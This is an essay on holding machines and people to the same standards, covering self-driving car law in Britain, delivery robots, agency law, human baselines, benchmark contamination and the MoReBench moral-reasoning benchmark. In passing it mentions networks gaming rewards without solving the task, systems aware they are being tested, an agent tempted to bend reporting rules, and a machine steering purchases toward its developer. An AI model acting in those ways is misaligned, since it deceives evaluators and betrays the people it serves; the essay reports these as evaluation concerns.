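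A self-driving car that killed eight people per billion miles would be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than a sober, attentive one, so whether it passes depends on which human standard we choose. We don't allow people to drive drunk just because enough of them do it to raise the average death rate. Refusing to allow this car would therefore be fair play.

Total deaths can also fall while deaths in one group rise. Suppose that on the five billion miles the machine takes over, human drivers would have killed 15 pedestrians and 35 people in cars, while the machine kills 25 pedestrians and five people in cars. The machine saves 20 lives overall but puts pedestrians, who may never use it, in more danger. They could reasonably ask the regulator to apply the human standard to pedestrian deaths separately, and the machine would then fail it.

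### Is every mismatch unfair?

Estrada gives the example of driverless cars, which we might expect to meet stricter safety standards than human drivers. This would breach fair play, but in his view the breach "doesn't necessarily imply the situation is unethical or requires correction". It shows that people have several standards for one task and no consistent framework for judging everyone who does it.

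This seems inconsistent with his earlier statement that a double standard is "patently unfair". But he adds the condition "other things equal", and people and driverless cars may differ in ways that matter. So a breach of fair play is best understood as a reason to ask for a justification. The regulator who allows machines only two deaths per billion miles must be able to explain why people are allowed to cause more.

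Estrada doesn't say what would count as a good answer, so his principle can't settle the dispute. A useful test of a reason is whether the person giving it would also apply it to people. If the regulator demands more of the machine because its sensors work in the dark, it should also demand more of a human driver whose car has the same sensors and an automatic brake. If it demands more because one fault may affect thousands of cars, it should also worry about a faulty brake in thousands of cars that people drive. A regulator that rejects these conclusions may be objecting to the machine itself.

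### Robots on the pavement

Estrada's main example is the delivery robot. In 2017, San Francisco lawmakers restricted autonomous deliveries on pavements, citing safety and the priority of pedestrians. Estrada asks whether such robots have a right to use public spaces. He also notes that people often bully service robots, and thinks the robots need protection whether or not they qualify as persons.

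A benchmark test is little help with delivery robots, because they don't need a person's intellectual and moral abilities. Estrada calls a comparison with human performance "at best mismatched, at worst insulting". He also rejects a comparison with guide dogs and other service animals. Animals can suffer, and they help people with disabilities use public places, whereas delivery robots probably can't suffer and mainly serve a company's customers.

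Instead, he says, people should ask what job the robot is doing and what standards already apply to anyone who does it. He finds a model in the law of agency, which Samir Chopra and Laurence White applied to artificial agents in a 2011 book. Under this law, an agent acts on behalf of another person, the principal, and has a duty to serve the principal's interest. Lawyers and accountants, for example, are agents of their clients. Whether an agent may act depends on how faithfully it can represent the principal and on what the job covers.

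The model suits some jobs well. Estrada applies it to social media bots that campaign for a political candidate. The bots act for whoever operates them, so the rules for campaign representatives can apply to them too. If a paid campaigner may not lie about the date of an election, a bot may not either. Applying these rules doesn't require anyone to decide whether the bot is a person or whether its posts sound human.

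The comparison with human couriers is less useful for deciding whether robots may use the pavement. A human courier may walk there because she is a member of the public, not because she works for a restaurant, so the standards for couriers don't explain why a robot should have the same right. They do help us judge a restriction. If a city bans robots because they block wheelchairs, it should also ban couriers from pushing trolleys of the same width at the same speed. If it bans only the robots, it needs a reason that doesn't apply to trolleys, such as the robots' failure to move aside when asked.

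Estrada worries that inconsistent standards would divide society into humans and machines. He considers the objection that standards based on roles would merely create new divisions and become a "3/5th compromise for robots". The phrase refers to the clause in the US Constitution that counted three-fifths of a state's enslaved population when allotting seats in Congress. He acknowledges that agency law developed partly from slavery and indentured servitude, which makes the objection more serious.

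He replies that working for a principal doesn't prevent anyone from having full legal standing, since lawyers remain persons while they act for clients. Being a principal is also a role with its own standards. A robot might become a principal for other robots, perhaps as their manager, and eventually for itself. But lawyers were persons before they had clients, so their example shows only that an agent can have full standing. It doesn't show that a robot could acquire standing by acting as an agent.

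It is also unclear whom the division would harm. If delivery robots can't suffer, as Estrada thinks likely, a lower status is no injustice to them. People might still be harmed. A company could replace its couriers with robots because the rules on working hours protect only people, or it could claim that nobody was responsible for what a robot did. If machines one day had interests, the comparison with slavery would become much more serious, and standards for couriers would not be enough to address it.

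### Standards without liability

Human agents follow rules, but they also answer for their mistakes. If an accountant loses a client's money through carelessness, the client can sue her and her profession can expel her. A robot can't pay damages, and expulsion would mean nothing to it. If answering for mistakes is part of an accountant's job, then a robot can't meet the full standard, even if its calculations are accurate.

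Agency law can partly deal with this, because an agent does not always need full legal capacity. A child too young to be bound by most contracts may be able to make one for a parent, who is then bound by it. The agent must act within the authority it has been given, and the principal takes on the resulting obligations. A robot could do this for a company without owning anything. However, the child is a legal person. The American Law Institute's 2006 *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents. Estrada's proposal would therefore extend the law, at least in the United States.

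Accidents are harder to fit into the model than contracts. When a courier carelessly knocks someone over at work, her employer usually has to pay because she herself did something wrong. If a robot can't owe anyone a duty of care, it can't be negligent, so its employer has no negligence to answer for. The victim would have to show that a person had made a mistake, perhaps in designing or maintaining the robot. This may be difficult even if the robot did something that would have been plainly careless in a courier.

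The law could avoid this difficulty by making the company liable, as it would be for an employee, whenever a courier would have been negligent to do what the robot did. The robot would have to meet the same standard of conduct as the courier, but someone else would bear the liability. So role standards do presuppose that somebody is liable, but not necessarily whoever does the job. Legislators would still have to decide whether the operator or the manufacturer should pay, and a robot's operator may have much less control over its behavior than an employer has over a courier's.

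Loyalty is harder to transfer than liability. A human agent must not secretly work against her principal, and she can refuse if someone else asks her to. Suppose the care home's machine recommends a more expensive mattress because its developer also sells mattresses. The home is nominally the principal, but the developer decides how the machine behaves. Fining the home would punish the victim. To hold the machine to the standard of a human buyer, the law would have to put the duty of loyalty on the developer.

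## What does a test with one standard for people and machines require?

Estrada defined the Fair Play Turing Test in one sentence and didn't explain how to run it. Anyone who wanted to would have to do roughly the following:

1. Name the task.
2. Find the standard that people already have to meet at that task.
3. Fix the pass mark and the number of attempts before anyone sees a result.
4. Match the instructions, time, tools and practice that people and machines get.
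5. Hide from the scorers who produced each answer.
6. Report how people did on the same test.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI tests, asks evaluators for several of these things, including an analysis plan written before the test and a full description of the marking scheme and the judges. The main difficulty is that a machine can pass an exam written for people and still lack abilities that a person with the same score would almost certainly have.

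### An exam for the night shift

Suppose the care home wants its machine to answer the telephone at night. The home already assesses each applicant for night work with 20 calls from actors. A supervisor marks each call acceptable or unacceptable under the written rules, and an applicant needs 16 acceptable calls to get the job. The machine can take the same exam.

The managers need to choose the pass mark before hearing the machine's calls. Otherwise they could set it just below or just above the machine's score, depending on whether they wanted the machine. They also need to fix the number of attempts. A machine that handles only 65 per cent of calls acceptably has about a 12 per cent chance of reaching a pass mark of 16 out of 20. If the developer can enter it ten times and report the best result, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 72 per cent, assuming the attempts are independent.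 If the home lets people retake the exam, it should give people and the machine the same number of attempts and count the failures.

Some mistakes should also lower the score by more than one call out of 20. A learner driver in Great Britain fails the practical test for a single serious or dangerous fault, however well the rest of the drive goes. The home might similarly fail any candidate who reads out a test result to an impostor. It has to set that rule before the exam and apply it to the workers as well.

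### Equal conditions

Unequal preparation can reverse the result of a comparison. Earlier research had suggested that language models handle sentences nested inside other sentences less reliably than people do. But the people had received instructions and substantial training, while the models had received neither. When the cognitive scientist Andrew Lampinen gave large models a simple prompt containing much less than the people's training, the models did better than the people had. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) cite his work in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* as evidence that researchers must match the conditions carefully.

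However, identical conditions are not always fair. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a creature knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. For example, babies apparently expect unsupported objects to fall, because when psychologists show them an object floating without support, they stare at it longer than at one resting on a surface. They may drop their toys only because they can't control their hands well, not because they know nothing about gravity.

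A fairer test can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee who grew up with a human family. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language, not just for speech.

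Firestone calls such comparisons "species-fair" and gives three guidelines for them. Researchers can limit the machine as people are limited, limit people as the machine is limited, or give each a version of the task that suits it. For example, image classifiers often have to choose from a fixed list of labels, so a classifier shown a meaningless pattern can't label it meaningless. In experiments published in 2019, Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone showed people such patterns and asked them to guess which label a machine had chosen. People guessed correctly more often than chance, so the machine's answers were less strange than they had seemed.

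It is still hard to tell how many of the known differences between people and machines come from unfair tests. *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* calls the status of neural networks as models of human vision unclear for this reason. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the distinction between competence and performance to language models. It also warns against treating a model's method as inferior just because people use a different one.

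The care home has a narrower interest than these researchers. If the machine fails because the telephone line in the exam room garbles its speech, the home should repair the line, since the line on the ward works. But if the machine garbles its own speech, residents' families will have the same trouble understanding it as the examiner, however much it knows. An employer should remove obstacles that exist only in the exam and keep those that are part of the job. The same rule applies to tools. Night workers can look up permitted callers on a screen, so the machine should have the list too. If the machine can search every resident's notes during a call, the workers should be able to search them during their exam.

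### Real people as the comparison

An examiner can also be unfair by scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence, which Buckner (2021) calls "anthropofabulation" in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*. He discusses four common complaints about deep neural networks: they need too much data, tiny changes to an image can fool them, nobody can interpret them, and they find ways of getting rewarded without solving the problem.

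AlphaGo's training supports the complaint about data. The program learned from more than 160,000 stored games of Go and then from over 100 million games against itself, while Lee Sedol, the champion it beat, can't have played more than 50,000 games in his life. Buckner replies that people learn from more examples than is commonly thought. He also argues that human decisions are opaque and that people are notorious for chasing rewards without doing what the rewards are meant to encourage.

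These replies work better against some uses of the complaints than others. If a critic says that a network can't be thinking because nobody can interpret it, it is a good answer that nobody can fully interpret a person either. That answer does little to help a care home whose machine makes inexplicable mistakes, because human mistakes follow patterns that supervisors know. The home needs to find out how often the machine and its human staff make mistakes, and whether anyone catches them in time.

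Ordinary tests of language models often include no real people. Ying and colleagues took 30 questions from each of nine well-known tests and put them to 117 people, who agreed with the official answers only 69.7 per cent of the time on average. Agreement was 72 per cent on a test of which actions are morally permissible and 88 per cent on a set of simple ethical questions. It was 45 per cent on a test of whether remarks are supportive, where guessing would have given 50 per cent. The official answer for the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" was that it is unsupportive, but people rated its supportiveness 69 out of 100 on average.

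A machine that matched every official answer on moral permissibility would therefore beat the average person by 28 percentage points, but this would show only that it agrees with the people who wrote the test. The gaps are too large to ignore, though the exact percentages may not hold for the full tests, because thirty questions is a small sample of each and the participants moved a slider instead of picking an answer.

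### Reporting the human score

A fair-play test still needs to be given to people, even though its pass mark comes from existing practice. Unless the home's experienced workers take the exam too, the home can't know whether it really holds its staff to 16. Their results also reveal faulty questions. If every experienced worker handles the same call "unacceptably", the supervisor should look again at the marking scheme.

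*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models know things that would help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under this standard, a developer should report how many people took part in the human baseline, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. It should also report their results, the resources they could use, and any differences between their test and the machine's. A developer with no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical and offer another point of comparison.

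*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' spring 2025 reports with the standard. All three included several of the recommended details, but inconsistently, and a few were missing from all three. Kevin Wei, Patricia Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines in 2025 and found that existing methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support many claims of "superhuman" performance. Their paper includes a checklist for designing and reporting better baselines.

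Blinding the scorers takes care in the telephone exam, because the machine's voice may reveal which calls it handled. The home can have a typist transcribe all the calls and give the supervisor only the text, but then she can't mark tone of voice, which matters to a frightened relative. She could mark the transcripts first and the recordings afterwards. If the machine's marks fell much further than the workers' on the recordings, she would have to work out whether its tone was worse or whether she had marked it down for being a machine.

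### Careful and competent drivers

British law is about to set a standard of this kind for self-driving cars. Under section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State must prepare a statement of safety principles for deciding whether a vehicle can travel autonomously and safely. The principles must aim for authorised vehicles to have a level of safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human ...", and for roads in Great Britain to be safer with these vehicles than without them.

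This part of the Act is not yet in force. The government published a draft statement in June 2026 (Department for Transport, *Automated vehicles*, 2026). According to *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, an October 2026 article by the technology trade association techUK, the department still has to analyse the responses. Both Houses of Parliament must then approve the statement before ministers can authorise any vehicle under the Act. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) says that most of the Act's remaining provisions should come into force in late 2027.

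Until then, companies can apply to run pilots without a safety driver under older laws. They must show that the driving system is at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver", mainly through a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence. Uber and the British company Wayve have offered robotaxis in London since 3 September 2026, but Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) explains that each has a licensed driver ready to take over.

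The Act allowed a higher standard, but the draft sets it at "equivalent". The Department for Transport argues that nobody has defined what driving better than a careful and competent person would mean. It also says that a higher standard would make Britain's rules differ from a draft United Nations regulation and delay vehicles that could save lives. Some respondents to an earlier consultation thought the standard too low for machines that don't get tired or drunk. People in government workshops were more willing to accept it once they understood that it is higher than the average driver's.

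Under the draft, human drivers used for comparison must be unimpaired, undistracted and obeying the traffic rules. Research by the American robotaxi company Waymo found 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles. The Department for Transport takes this as evidence that such cars are already safer than the average driver, but it is weaker evidence that they meet the proposed standard, because careful and competent drivers also crash less than average.

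### Is this fair play or a human-level bar?

The Act's wording looks like a human-level bar because it compares the vehicles' safety with the level that a group of people reach. The law already held human drivers to the "careful and competent" standard. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, a person commits the offence of careless driving if their driving falls below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver. No actual driver is careful all the time, but courts convict real people for falling short of this standard, so it is not an example of what Buckner calls anthropofabulation.

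The draft statement is closer to fair play because it describes conduct instead of setting a number of crashes. Its ten principles include obeying traffic laws, staying in control, responding to hazards and adapting to the weather. Most of them would be equally good advice for a learner driver. The Department for Transport expects self-driving cars to drive differently from people in some ways, so it isn't asking them to be indistinguishable from human drivers. The principle that a vehicle should behave predictably favours some resemblance to human driving, but only so that other people can tell what the vehicle will do.

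The department rejected a target such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, partly because nobody could show in time that a vehicle had met it. In the hypothetical country where sober, attentive drivers kill seven people per billion miles, suppose that a self-driving car has killed nobody after *n* miles. If its true rate were *λ* deaths per mile, the chance of such a clean record would be e^(−*λn*). To rule out a rate of seven per billion or more at the usual 5 per cent level, the company would need

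*n* = −ln(0.05) / *λ* ≈ 3 / (7 × 10⁻⁹) ≈ 430 million miles.

A pilot program with 100 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take about 86 years to cover that distance. Less serious crashes happen more often, so their rate could be measured sooner, but the department says that its collision statistics may be incomplete and that local figures are sometimes unreliable.

The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs driving tests, has instead worked with the vehicle approval agency to apply an assessment framework for driving examiners to the behaviour of automated vehicles. The Dutch authority is considering a similar approach, which would define a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the country's training programme for examiners. This is a fair-play standard because people who want to be examiners have to meet it, but ordinary motorists can get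 a licence without driving that well.

DVSA's *Driving Examiner Recruitment Assessment Drive* (2025) describes a driving assessment for would-be examiners in Britain. They drive for about 45 minutes on various roads and carry out a reversing manoeuvre. For about five minutes they must also say what they observe, which risks they are putting first and how they plan to respond. A car could produce a commentary too, but it might not match the process that controlled the steering, just as the language model's account of its own addition did not match how it had added. The draft principles leave explainability to other parts of the regulations.

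The requirement to make the roads safer overall has no equivalent for people. A learner doesn't have to show that Britain's roads would be safer with her driving, and she wouldn't get a licence if she had to. The draft also says that a vehicle should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users, and ministers will have to report each year on how the whole fleet performs. These extra demands depart from fair play, but there is good reason for at least the yearly report, because thousands of cars may share one fault.

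The British standard combines both approaches. It takes its description of good driving from the law for people and adds a requirement about results that applies only to machines. The Department for Transport connects the two by assuming that vehicles that behave as careful and competent drivers do will be as safe as those drivers. This assumption is reasonable for people, but less so for a machine that has shown the right behaviour on a limited number of test drives.

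### The same score for a different reason

A driving test samples a small part of driving. It works because people who have the skills it tests also tend to have many of the skills it leaves out. Someone who notices cyclists in town for 40 minutes can almost certainly recognise a cyclist on a country road, and will recognise a bus lying on its side. Examiners don't test these skills, because any adult who could pass the rest of the exam would have them. But Firestone describes an image-recognition system that classified an overturned school bus on a wintry road as a snowplough. A driving test in which every bus was upright might not reveal that fault.

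A test has measurement equivalence if the same score supports the same conclusion about every kind of test-taker. In statistical terms, for any score *x* and any level of ability *θ*,

P(*x* | *θ*, person) = P(*x* | *θ*, machine).

Here *θ* is ability at the whole job, not only the part the exam covers. The equation means a person and a machine who are equally good at the job have the same chance of each score. If it doesn't hold, the home can use the same exam and pass mark for both and still end up with a machine worse than any worker it would have hired.

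A machine can easily match a person's exam score while knowing much less about the subject if the questions were in its training data. Suppose the home's staff must also pass a written exam on handling medicines, with 50 questions and a pass mark of 40. A publisher has put 35 of the questions online with answers, and the machine memorised them in training. It knows enough about medicines to answer 40 per cent of any others, so it gets six of the remaining 15 right and scores 41. A worker who has never seen the website and knows 82 per cent of the subject also scores 41. On 50 new questions of the same difficulty, the machine would get about 20 right and fail, while the worker would get about 41 right and pass.

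| | Original exam | New exam | Result on the new exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | 41 | 41 | Pass |
| Machine | 41 | 20 | Fail |

More generally, if the machine has memorised a share *c* of the questions and knows a share *k* of the subject, its expected score as a share of the total is

*s* = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *k*.

An examiner who knew *c* could solve for *k*. For example, if *s* is 0.82 and *c* is 0.7, *k* is 0.4. But outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on, and even the developer may not know how much it memorised. Partial memorisation is harder to correct for, since a model may have seen a question in different words or read a discussion of the answer.

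People memorise old exam papers too, so examiners write new ones, and the home can do the same for everyone. It should check that workers find the old and new exams about equally hard, because otherwise the machine's lower score might only mean that the new questions are harder. *Evaluation Cards* asks evaluators to report how they control for this problem, usually called contamination, as well as for gaming and a system's awareness that it is being tested.

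Even with new questions, a pass doesn't support the same conclusion about a machine as about a person if the machine lacks an ability that the exam never tests. A worker who can calculate a dose can also see that the resident in front of her is choking and shouldn't be swallowing a tablet. The medicines exam has no question about that, so the home would have to test the machine on such cases separately before drawing the same conclusion about it.

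The home applies the same standard to both even though the machine now takes a longer exam, because it wants the same competence from each and already has good evidence that the worker has part of it. Medical regulators do something similar when they ask doctors who trained abroad for proof of knowledge that a local degree already guarantees. But someone who dislikes machines could keep inventing tests forever. The home can guard against this by adding a test only if it covers something the job requires, and by giving it to a sample of its workers as well. If the workers fail it too, it isn't part of the standard the home applies to people.

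### Marking moral reasoning

The home's telephone exam tests whether someone follows rules, but many moral problems have no rule that settles them. *MoReBench* (2025) tries to grade the reasoning in such cases without requiring a particular conclusion. It has 1,000 dilemmas, some from everyday life and some in which an AI has to act on its own. In one, someone must decide whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked out of kindness. In another, a research agent could bend the reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

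Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote the marking schemes. Each scheme has at least 20 criteria, which cover whether the reasoning identifies what matters, is clear, weighs the considerations against one another, helps the person decide, and avoids illegal or harmful advice. The expert who wrote the scheme gives each criterion a weight from −3 to +3, with negative weights for things a good answer should avoid, and another expert reviews the scheme.

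A scheme for the care home might give three points for noticing that a caller isn't on the resident's list, two for offering to ring her back through the nurse, one for acknowledging that she is upset, and minus three for reading out the result. An answer that notices she isn't on the list, acknowledges that she is upset and keeps the result private, but doesn't offer to ring back, satisfies criteria carrying seven of the nine points of weight, or 78 per cent.

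A language model does the marking, because the full set contains 23,018 criteria. To check it, the researchers had two experts mark the same answers from three models. The experts agreed well with each other (Cohen's *κ* = 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). The chosen marker, GPT-oss-120b, scored 76 out of 100 for agreement with an expert, on a measure that balances its two kinds of error. It cost under $2 to run on the sample, compared with $156 for GPT-5, which scored only one point higher. GPT-oss-120b is an OpenAI model and marked OpenAI models, including itself, so a skeptical reader might want a second marker from another company.

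The researchers mainly marked the models' written reasoning rather than their final answers. Across 14 models, the reasoning met an average of 81 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 48 per cent of those about weighing considerations logically. The paper's summary of these results gives lower averages, 77.5 and 41.5 per cent, which don't match its figures for the individual models. The scores barely correlated with the models' results in mathematics, coding or general knowledge. In several families the smaller models did better, apparently because they wrote out more of their reasoning and so met more criteria. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

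These results don't show whether the models reason about morality better or worse than people. Six experts wrote about 500 words of reasoning for each of 30 dilemmas, making some of it deliberately good and some deliberately bad, and the good reasoning averaged 0.53. Another five experts wrote good arguments for the opposite conclusions and averaged 0.55. But *MoReBench* used these essays to check the marking schemes, not as a human baseline. The experts had to defend assigned conclusions at a set length, while the models chose their own conclusions and had no length limit. For models whose developers keep the reasoning private, the researchers could mark only a generated summary of it.

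The scale is also uncertain, because the paper describes scores from 0 to 100, but its printed formula counts a missed criterion as −1, which gives a scale from −1 to 1. On that scale, 0.53 would mean that the experts satisfied about 77 per cent of the weight, not 53 per cent. Either way, experienced moral philosophers trying to write well fell far short of full marks, so a developer who takes full marks as the human standard would be holding the machine to a higher standard than these experts met.

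The researchers keep half of the dilemmas private so that future models can't learn the marking schemes. This is sensible, but it protects the schemes better than the dilemmas. Many of the dilemmas come from published collections and case studies, so a model may have read other people's arguments about them.

### Whose marking scheme?

A marking scheme brings back the choice between moral theories that the MTT was meant to avoid, because someone has to decide which considerations deserve points. In *MoReBench*, essays with opposite conclusions got similar scores, which is some evidence that the schemes don't favour one side. But a test on 30 dilemmas could miss a modest bias, and the essays all came from the same kind of experts who wrote the schemes. About 83 per cent of those experts were from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, and nearly three-quarters were men. They might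 agree on what is relevant and still leave out something that a devout Hindu or a Confucian would put first.

The rule against illegal advice also assumes a disputed moral position. People who hid refugees from murderous governments broke the law, and most people now think they were right to do so. A marking scheme that deducted points for recommending such an act would penalise good moral reasoning.

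In a smaller set of 150 dilemmas in *MoReBench*, the model must reason within a named moral theory, so scoring the answers does not require choosing between theories. The models averaged 66 per cent for Kant's ethics and 65 per cent for Bentham's, but only 58 per cent for Aristotle's. These scores measure how well a model can apply a given theory, but the user still has to choose which theory it should apply.

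Ying and colleagues suggest another approach for questions with no agreed answer, which is to compare the spread of a model's answers with the spread of people's. This suits their purpose of testing whether an AI is human-like. As a standard of conduct, it would have the same fault as the benchmark reading, because a model could get full marks by expressing people's prejudices as often as people do.

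On the fair-play interpretation, whoever already sets the standard for people should also set it for the machine. The care home's managers, the law and the nursing profession decide what a night worker may tell a caller, and workers have to comply whether they privately follow Kant or Bentham. The home doesn't need a moral theory to apply the same rules to a machine, but any mistakes in the rules will carry over to the test. If the rules let staff ignore residents who complain too often, the machine can neglect those residents and still pass.

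People sometimes judge moral reasoning without requiring a particular verdict. In the Intercollegiate Ethics Bowl, an American contest whose cases *MoReBench* draws on, teams of students discuss moral problems and answer judges' questions. The judges score how clearly and thoughtfully each team deals with the issues. A machine could compete on the same terms if all the teams typed their answers. Winning would show that it argues as well as good students do, by the judges' standards, but winning doesn't qualify a person for a job such as nursing.

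Where no rule exists, the home could ask a panel whether they would accept each response if a member of staff gave it, without telling them who actually did. A response would be acceptable if at least a share *t* of the panel said yes. Suppose that half the panel would accept only a kind lie to a dying resident and the other half would accept only the painful truth. If *t* is 40 per cent, both responses are acceptable, and the machine may give either. If *t* is 60 per cent, neither is acceptable, and every candidate fails that question. By choosing *t*, the home decides how much moral disagreement it will tolerate among its staff.
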